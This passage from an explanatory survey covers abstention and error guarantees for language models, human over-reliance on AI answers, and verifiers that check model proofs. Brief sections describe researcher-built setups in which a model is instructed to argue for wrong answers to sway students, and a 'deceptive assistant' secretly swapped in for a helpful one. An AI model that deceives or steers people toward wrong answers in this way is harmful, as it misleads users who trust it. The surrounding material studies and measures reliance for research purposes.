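| 99% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 97% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 85% | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% |

The guaranteed method accepts only 600 answers. A developer who looked only at the observed error rates would accept 800, but the guaranteed method rejects that threshold because the true selective risk there could easily be above 5%. The confidence levels in the first column do not have to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to rank the answers.

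Testing several thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% failure probability among the six thresholds, but that raises the bound in the third row to 5.1%, so the system could accept only 400 answers. Fixed-sequence testing allows more answers. It starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. The developer can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. No further correction is needed, so the system can still accept 600 answers.

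The choice of bound matters too. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that adds √(ln 20/(2n)) to the observed error rate when n answers pass. When 600 answers pass, this bound is 8.0%, and no threshold in the table would meet a 5% target with it.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how much difference the upper bound makes. They used language models to judge which of two summaries people would prefer, with a target of 90% agreement, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate alone, the system met the target in 47.5% of runs. A system with upper bounds, designed to meet the target in at least 90% of runs, did so in 90.8%.

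Dong and Shinnou tested their method on seven language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows answer rates for three of them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when the method used the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Answer rate, 5% target | Answer rate, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 52% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% |
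| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | almost 100% |

At the 5% target, LLaMA answered more questions than the larger Qwen model despite making more errors overall. A selective system needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and a more accurate model doesn't always have one. For the smallest model, no threshold passed in 34 of the 100 random splits, so the 24% is an average over the other 66. With Hoeffding's bound, six of the seven models never qualified for the 5% target.

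Finding no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, which can make the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Suppose a method returns no threshold in 95% of splits, a bad one in 4% and a good one in 1%. Such a method would satisfy a 95% guarantee, even though four-fifths of the thresholds it returns are bad. Something similar may have happened with Vicuna-13B on a set of commonsense questions. The method tested found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and in those the accepted answers were wrong 5.5% of the time on average.

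Dong and Shinnou's proof also doesn't cover the algorithm they ran in their experiments. The proof divides the failure probability among a fixed list of thresholds. The algorithm tests every score in the held-out data as a threshold, each at the full failure probability, and keeps the most permissive one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. The error rates in the experiments were still mostly below the targets.

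### Errors among the accepted answers

If Bob receives an accepted answer, he knows that at most about 5% of such answers are wrong. This is more useful to him than a 10% error rate across all answers, but it is still a marginal guarantee, now over a smaller population. The ε/δ bound applies again, where ε is the selective risk and δ is the critical set's share of the accepted answers.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 held-out questions are about drug interactions, and the model gets 35 of them right. At the 90% threshold, the system accepts 20 of the model's answers to these questions, and 10 of those are wrong. Abstention has raised overall accuracy from 90% to 97% but lowered accuracy on drug interactions from 70% to 50%. The guarantee of 5% selective risk allows up to 30 errors among 600 answers, so all 20 answers about drug interactions could be wrong without violating it.

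The threshold removes low-confidence errors, so the remaining errors are ones on which the model was confident, and the user can't find them by looking at the score again. A developer could set a separate threshold for drug interactions, but certifying a 5% error target takes about 60 accepted answers without an error, and this held-out set contains only 50 drug-interaction questions.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained image and text classifiers on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature often accompanies the correct label. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs from a chest x-ray. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones a doctor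 most needs to find because they may not yet have a diagnosis.

As the researchers made the threshold stricter, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much less consistent:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy in this group fell. The more confident the model was about someone in the group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
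- On the x-rays and two other datasets, accuracy in this group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as the overall answer rate fell to 50%. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%.

Part of the gap could arise because some groups start with more errors. To check this, Jones and colleagues compared the real systems with a baseline that accepted the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, but picked them at random from all the model's right and wrong answers, regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst group because they made disproportionately many confident errors there.

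Their theory counts confidence as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and covers cases where the resulting distribution is symmetric. Under a further condition on the distribution's shape, raising the confidence threshold steadily increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and steadily lowers it for a group that starts below 50%. This suggests making accuracy more equal across groups before adding abstention. When the researchers trained models to do well on every group, abstention improved accuracy for every group. But that training required group labels, which developers won't have for groups no one has identified.

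### When abstention gives certainty

In one special case, abstention can guarantee that every accepted answer is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the training labels contain no errors and that the true rule belongs to a known class of possible rules. The system discards every rule that conflicts with a training example, then answers a new question only if all the remaining rules give the same answer. The true rule is never discarded, so any answer that all the remaining rules give must be correct.

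Suppose a substance is toxic at or above some whole-number dose between 0 and 100, and tests show that a dose of 30 is safe and a dose of 34 is toxic. The cut-off must be 31, 32, 33 or 34. The system can classify doses up to 30 as safe and doses from 34 up as toxic with certainty, and it abstains on 31, 32 and 33. The guarantee is conditional because it holds for each dose and not just on average, so no critical set can contain errors.

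El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with zero errors can answer more questions. For a finite class of rules, they also show that the abstention rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. However, their bound on the abstention rate grows in proportion to the number of rules in the class. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the number of possible settings has almost five billion digits, which makes the bound too large to limit the abstention rate.

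With an infinite class of rules, even a simple one, the method can fail completely. If the rules separate two kinds of case with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, any error-free system must abstain on every case under some distributions of data. Under more favourable distributions, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters, the system can still answer a useful share of cases. It can also decide efficiently whether to answer, by adding the new case to the training data with each label in turn and abstaining if such a boundary can still separate the data both times.

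Questions put to a language model rarely meet the proof's assumptions. Labels contain mistakes, many questions have no single correct answer, and nobody can list a class of rules that is sure to include the correct one. If the class leaves out the correct rule, the rules that fit the data can all agree on a wrong answer, and the system will give it. Agreement among ten answers sampled from one language model doesn't make the answer certain either, because the samples all come from one model, which may be wrong. The proof requires agreement among every rule that fits the data.

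### Confidently wrong answers

Many selective systems for language models still rely on agreement between samples, usually through semantic entropy. A score of zero means all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions have a score of zero and the system answers 45 of them wrong. No threshold on semantic entropy can separate the 45 wrong answers from the 255 correct ones, so the selective risk cannot go below 15% unless the system abstains on every question.

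Phillips and colleagues studied this problem in four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (open-ended versions of medical exam questions). For each question, a model gave one main answer and ten more samples for measuring semantic entropy. Another language model judged whether the main answer was correct.

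They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, the classifier from the previous section that uses the model's internal state. The probe needs labelled answers for training but no extra samples in use. The researchers also combined the two methods, partly because their scores were only moderately correlated. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked the answers better for Llama and Ministral, the probe did better for Qwen, and the two tied for Gemma.

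The researchers then set thresholds for a range of target error rates and measured the actual error rates on separate test questions. With Ministral on BioASQ, systems using only entropy-based scores could not get below a 15% error rate without abstaining on almost every question. At strict targets, their actual error rates stayed well above the target, but adding the probe brought them much closer to it.

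The table gives the average distance between the target and actual error rates, in percentage points, for targets from 5% to 30%. In each cell, the first number is for semantic entropy alone and the second is for semantic entropy combined with the probe.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 7.3 → 9.5 | 33.2 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.5 → 7.7 | 19.7 → 38.9 | 59.8 → 37.4 |
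| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5 → 5.7 | 9.4 → 7.9 | 51.9 → 65.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6 → 2.9 | 7.1 → 6.1 | 19.6 → 53.2 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy alone, but by this measure it did better than semantic entropy in only five of the twelve cases. The clearest gain was for Gemma on TriviaQA. For Qwen on the same questions, the combination ranked right and wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, but its error rates were further from the targets. The probe helped more consistently when the researchers added it to the average probability of the answer's tokens, a score that takes less compute. That combination came closer to the targets in eight cases, did worse in three and tied in one.

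These distances are imprecise. The researchers used only 150 questions to set each threshold and 150 to test it, and they used the observed error rate without an upper bound. If a system answers 45 of the test questions, a single error changes its error rate by more than two points. So some of the missed targets probably come from how the researchers set the thresholds, not from the scores. The MedicalQA figures are the hardest to interpret, because the models were right on only 17% to 23% of those questions and the measure treats a system that abstains on everything as if it had answered everything.

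The results are still good evidence that a selective system can fail because its score can't detect certain errors. An upper bound on the error rate would show that the target can't be met, but would not produce a better score. This experiment doesn't address how often larger models make such errors.

### Judges that pass hard cases on

An abstention matters less if another model can answer the question. *Trust or Escalate* applies this idea to language models that judge which of two outputs is better, a common substitute for human reviewers. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds with upper bounds and fixed-sequence testing, using about 500 human judgments.

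The judges were badly overconfident when Jung and colleagues measured their confidence by the probability of their verdict or asked them to state it. The researchers therefore showed each judge examples of preferences from five human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the five resulting probabilities. This cut GPT-4's calibration error on one benchmark from 0.22 to 0.10.

When GPT-4 judged every case in a set of conversations with chatbots, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade judged 79% of cases, and the two cheaper models handled 88% of those. A version that queried each judge only once per case cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for every case. With a 90% target, the cascade judged 48% of cases.

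The system tended to abstain where people disagreed with each other. On average, 82% of human annotators chose the majority answer in the cases it skipped, compared with 90% in the cases it judged. The guarantee also held when the tested outputs came from different chatbots than the calibration data did. The system met its target in more than 90% of runs, although at the 85% target its answer rate fell from 63% to 55%.

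*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* objects that the method assumes the judge disagrees with people less as its confidence rises, which may not be true in practice. The paper proposes training a separate confidence estimator. The guarantee can be proved without this assumption if the developer fixes the list of thresholds in advance and stops testing at the first failure. But if the confidence score often violates the assumption, testing will stop early and the system will judge fewer cases.

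The guarantee is about agreement with people, so it covers correctness only where people judge correctly. If the judges and annotators both prefer a fluent answer with a subtle mistake, the system can meet its target while approving that answer.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain when its chance of being right is too low. One such method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Under Chow's rule, a model trained this way should answer whenever it has at least a 50% chance of being right. Changing the reward for abstaining to 0.5 would raise this threshold to 75%, and changing it to −0.5 would lower it to 25%.

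In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with these three rewards answered about equally often. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the answer rate was 77% with the highest reward for abstaining and 79% with the lowest. Answer rates varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. A developer who wants a more cautious model therefore can't rely on changing the reward, but can raise the confidence threshold if the system has a separate one.

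A fair comparison of the two approaches requires both to answer the same share of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy is not necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold until the two systems' answer rates matched. They then split the difference in selective risk into a part due to better answers and a part due to better choices about which answers to withhold.

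For example, suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong before any training, and the system must answer 800 of them. If 84% of the 200 withheld answers would have been wrong, abstention removes 168 errors. That leaves 132 errors in the 800 answers given, a selective risk of 16.5%. If training also turns a net 40 of those wrong answers into right ones, 92 errors remain and the risk falls to 11.5%.

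These figures are close to the averages in the study. About 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld would originally have been wrong, and a threshold on semantic entropy did equally well. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which lowered its selective risk by about 5 points on average. It was also better at selecting which answers to withhold than thresholds on weaker confidence scores.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and added a threshold on a correctness probe afterwards. At matched answer rates, the average selective risk was 26.0%, compared with 27.4% for TruthRL. The advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL did slightly better on average. The gains over two other abstention-training methods were larger, at 8 and 9 points. Even a threshold on the original model beat both of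 those methods on average.

Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse at indicating which answers were wrong, especially in Llama. Semantic entropy became less useful there, while a probe that the researchers retrained on the new model held up better. A developer who updates a model therefore needs to recheck the confidence score as well as the threshold.

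## How people treat one answer from a model they know is usually right

A person usually decides whether to act on a selective system's answer, and may have to take over when the system abstains. That person often knows that the model is right most of the time. How much protection they add depends on whether they can spot the wrong answers.

### Two rates behind one score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95% of them right. One reviewer accepts every answer. Another rejects 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 57 of the 950 right ones.

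| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95.0% |
| Checks each answer | 893 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 93.3% |

The reviewer who catches nothing gets the higher score. If u is the share of right answers a reviewer accepts, v is the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects, and A is the model's accuracy, the reviewer's score on yes-or-no questions is Au + (1 − A)v. This beats deference only if

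v/(1 − u) > A/(1 − A)

At 95% accuracy the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For the second reviewer, the ratio is about 13, which is too low. At 75% accuracy, a ratio above 3 is enough.

The comparison changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the required ratio at 95% accuracy falls to 1.9, and the second reviewer does less than a third as much harm as the first.

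Researchers who study reliance on AI therefore often report the two rates separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions into four groups by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes users who follow every suggestion from an accurate system as merely complying. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

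### Reviewers who knew the model was mostly right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested reviewers who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 participants recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

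Half the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two options before the conversation. This was meant to make them consider the alternative and so reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments did better. The researchers had not committed to that comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities on average.

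Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right, so v was 37.5%. The overall score of 71% then implies that u was about 82%. Participants were therefore about twice as likely to go against the model when it was wrong as when it was right. They scored lower than the model because its accuracy was 75%, and outscoring it would have required a ratio of more than three.

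Even the 37.5% overstates how well people can catch a model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. The remaining 12 included slips and one case of outside help. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose errors are consistent with each other.

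The second study gave reviewers much more time. It recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

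This help made no significant difference. The group that received it scored 73% and the other group 74%. This was partly because many of the research questions were unhelpful. Experts who looked at the model's 12 wrong answers judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing any model answer also scored 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to conclude that seeing the model's answers lowered the others' scores, but these results show that a determined non-expert could answer most of the questions.

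Reviewers in both halves of the main study became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, quotes participants who treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support. One participant, who had found nothing against a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

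Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A reviewer who is 75% confident that an answer is right and finds no contradiction should become about 78% confident. This will happen with four out of five wrong answers, so rising confidence in wrong answers does not prove bias, because a weak check would also produce it. The participant quoted above went much further and said that 100% would have been a fair answer.

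### Knowing the answer or checking it

These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, at 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to have done better.

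Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they did not. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and the model is right on 75% of any group of questions. With this strategy, the pair gets 82.5% right (30 + 0.75 × 70) without the person evaluating any arguments. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

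The transcripts are only suggestive, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more errors. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of the 2022 experiment, which used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. There too, people with a model did better than the model alone, but the length of the conversation made no difference.

People can add less to a newer model's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human raters on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored 77.8%. Choosing by confidence scored 69.3%, because the model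 was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. People mostly became better at accepting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

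Debate between two models may help judges more than the single exchange of arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is instead in a consultancy, where a single model argues for its answer. Judges have done worse in consultancies than in debates, but in those experiments the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred would have been right only 50% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no protocol that had worked better for human judges than consulting a leading model that picks its own answer.

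### How a good record changes reliance

Earlier experiments, mostly with specialised systems that gave advice in a fixed format, found that people rely more on a system when told it is more accurate. According to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, no study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the accuracy that people were told about or observed. They varied the observed accuracy. Students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer to each. In one experiment, it argued for the right answer to either all or none of the first four questions. It then argued for the wrong answer to the fifth, which students had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%.

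The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer. Some learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

| Model's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record had no significant effect. When feedback showed students how reliable the model had been, those who had seen it do well rejected its one wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had seen it fail. Learning that a model is usually right therefore makes people more likely to accept its next answer, so they accept more of its right answers but reject fewer of its wrong ones.

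Jones and colleagues found that trust usually started high and fell with evidence of errors, so users who never learn the correct answers may never lose that trust. However, the students had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On their first question, before the model had any record, students who were confident and initially disagreed with the model accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. When they were unsure, as Bob is whenever he asks the model, wrong answers persuaded them at least as often as right ones.

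*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a similar result. In the last round, a deceptive assistant silently replaced a helpful one, and accuracy fell to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video.

Paying people for accuracy may help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants rewarded for accuracy relied on the AI less, overrode it more often and answered more accurately. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, a later wave of participants could earn $15 for each right answer, but the group without research questions scored 74% in both waves. The results may differ because extra effort helps only when people have some way of finding the error.

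### Confidence, explanations and sources

A signal about the particular answer could raise both rates. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge how likely a model's answer was to be right from its explanation alone. The participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording so that the model sounded unsure where its internal confidence was low, people overestimated its accuracy less and got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

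This method is limited by how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that on realistic factual questions, a right answer typically gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. With scores of that quality, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% can require discarding more than half of the right answers. Confident wording can also mislead people. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers 55% to 79% of the time, depending on the language.

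Explanations and sources have different effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, along with model responses, half of which were wrong. The last two columns below use the formula above to combine the participants' rates, first for a model that is right half the time and then for one that is right 95% of the time.

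| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Score at 50% accuracy | Score at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When sources were provided, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click on any. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

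### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in a model's correctness requires access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They consider trust warranted if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it, and they propose a way to test this. An experimenter can measure people's trust, make the model worse and measure again. If trust stays the same, something else must be causing it, such as a polished interface.

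Jones and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. Without feedback, students trusted a model that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right, so their trust was unwarranted. With feedback, their trust followed the model's record. But Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust is always trust in something specific, which they call a contract. The students had good grounds to believe that the model was usually right, but they could not tell from its record whether its next answer would be right.

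They describe two ways that trust can be warranted. A person can understand the model's reasoning and see that it matches good reasoning on the subject. This is hard for people who don't know the subject, and most of Recchia and colleagues' participants didn't. A person can also rely on an evaluation, such as a benchmark whose questions resemble their own, though this supports trust only in the model's average performance.

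Deference can still be reasonable, because a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will be right most often by accepting everything from a 95% accurate model. But this reviewer catches no errors, so an organisation that counts them as a safeguard has the same error rate as it would without one. Training on the reviewer's approval can also favour the errors that get through, as a later section discusses.

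### What artificial error rates limit

Experimenters have a practical reason to use models that are often wrong. If the model in Recchia and colleagues' second study had been 99% accurate, participants would have seen an average of one wrong answer per two sets of 48 questions, far too few to measure v. That model was therefore wrong a quarter of the time, and the one in Kim and colleagues' study was wrong half the time. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which their models were only 50% to 63% accurate.

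An overall score from such an experiment may not apply to a more accurate model. In the table above, sources alone score best at 50% accuracy, but explanations alone beat them once accuracy passes about 75%. Reporting u and v separately solves this problem only if both rates stay the same when errors become rarer.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people looking for a target in images miss it more often when it is rare. In one condition, where 10% of the images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling their judgments increased the share missed. If seven reviewers each miss an error 55% of the time and their misses are independent, a majority vote will miss it about 61% of the time. The participants were labelling images, not checking a model's answers, but if the same effect holds, reviewers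 of a 99% accurate model will catch a smaller share of its errors than the experiments suggest.

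## Checking answers one at a time with proofs and verifiers

Reviewers who can't tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones add little protection. On some tasks, a computer program can tell right answers from wrong ones if the model gives a proof with each answer, as Amit and colleagues propose. The program checks each answer individually, so Bob would not have to infer anything from an average.

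### Provers and verifiers

The idea of checking a single answer with a verifier comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover claims that y is the correct answer to question x. The verifier, a fast program that people have written and analysed, can question the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. The verifier must use less computation than the prover, because otherwise it could work out the answer itself.

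Suppose a model gives 42 as the greatest common divisor of 294 and 126. It can prove this by supplying two more numbers, 1 and −2. The verifier checks that 42 divides both 294 and 126, and that 1 × 294 − 2 × 126 = 42. Any number that divides both 294 and 126 must also divide this combination, so no common divisor can be larger than 42. A wrong answer always fails at least one of these checks. For example, 84 does not divide 126, and 21 divides both numbers, but no whole-number multiples of 294 and 126 add up to 21.

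A verifier needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** some honest prover can get the verifier to accept the correct answer to every question.
- **Soundness:** for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error.

In the divisor example, s is zero. Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code. Its definition involves no distribution of questions, so the protection can't be weaker on a rare group of inputs. Even if a model got every critical case wrong, a verifier with an s of one in a million would accept each of those answers with probability at most one in a million.

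The model's success at proving its answers, however, is an average. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that it convinces the verifier when the question comes from the distribution μ. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. This puts a lower limit on the model's accuracy A:

1. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so β is at most the probability of an accepted right answer plus the probability of an accepted wrong one.
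2. The probability of an accepted right answer is at most A.
3. The probability of an accepted wrong answer is at most s, by soundness.
4. So β ≤ A + s, which means that A ≥ β − s.

A model that proves 96% of its answers to a verifier with an s of 1% is therefore right on at least 95% of questions. The unproved 4% could still include every critical case, but the user would see which answers lacked a proof. With an ordinary error, the user gets no warning.

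### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model trains on questions with correct answers and accepted proofs, which it learns to reproduce token by token. If a fast enough conventional algorithm exists, it can supply the proofs. Otherwise, a developer can sometimes choose a proof first and then construct a question to match, though the model may then learn quirks of the construction.

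Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no example proofs. The model writes its own answers and proofs, the developer runs the verifier on them, and training reinforces only the accepted ones. The model must already produce some proofs that the verifier accepts, or there is nothing to reinforce, so developers can start with Transcript Learning and continue with reinforcement learning.

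The researchers tested both methods on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small network with 6.3 million parameters and a test set of 1,000 pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

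The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the two extra numbers. They helped far more than reinforcement learning, which started from a model that proved fewer than half of its answers. Reinforcement learning took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning. Models trained with intermediate steps also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed.

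A missing proof was weak evidence of a mistake. With plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, but about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. With intermediate steps, that share was about 65%. A user should treat a rejected answer as unsupported and either ask again or rely on the model's overall accuracy. Each skill needed its own verifier and trained model.

### When accuracy still matters

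Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Someone holding an accepted answer wants to know something different, namely the chance that it is wrong. Bayes' rule connects the two. If the verifier accepts a share c of right answers and a share s of wrong ones, then:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − A)s / (Ac + (1 − A)s)

If a model is right only 1% of the time, a million answers include about 10,000 right ones and 990,000 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every right answer, and each wrong answer with probability s, would accept about one wrong answer if s is one in a million. About 1 in 10,000 accepted answers would then be wrong. If s is 0.1, the verifier would accept about 99,000 wrong answers, and about 91% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

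The table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong for other combinations, again with c = 1.

| Model's accuracy | s = 0.1 | s = 0.001 | s = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

A user with a weak verifier still depends heavily on the model's accuracy. When the verifier is strong, low accuracy mainly adds time, because a model that is right 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts for each accepted answer. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (s = 0), every accepted answer is right, whatever the model's accuracy.

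The table treats accuracy as the same on every question. If the model can never answer a question correctly, any answer that the verifier accepts is wrong, however small s is. Soundness still limits how often this happens, because the probability of accepting a wrong answer in k attempts is at most ks. For a thousand attempts and an s of one in a million, this limit is 0.1%. With an s of 0.1, a user who kept trying could expect to accept a wrong answer after about ten attempts.

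A user can also lower the soundness error s by running the verifier again, if its mistakes come from its own random choices. Six independent runs with an s of 0.1 give a combined error of one in a million. Repetition doesn't help if the verifier has a bug, since the same faulty proof will pass every time.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians already use strict verifiers such as Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks every logical step. In 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of several famous results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture with a Lean version in October, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

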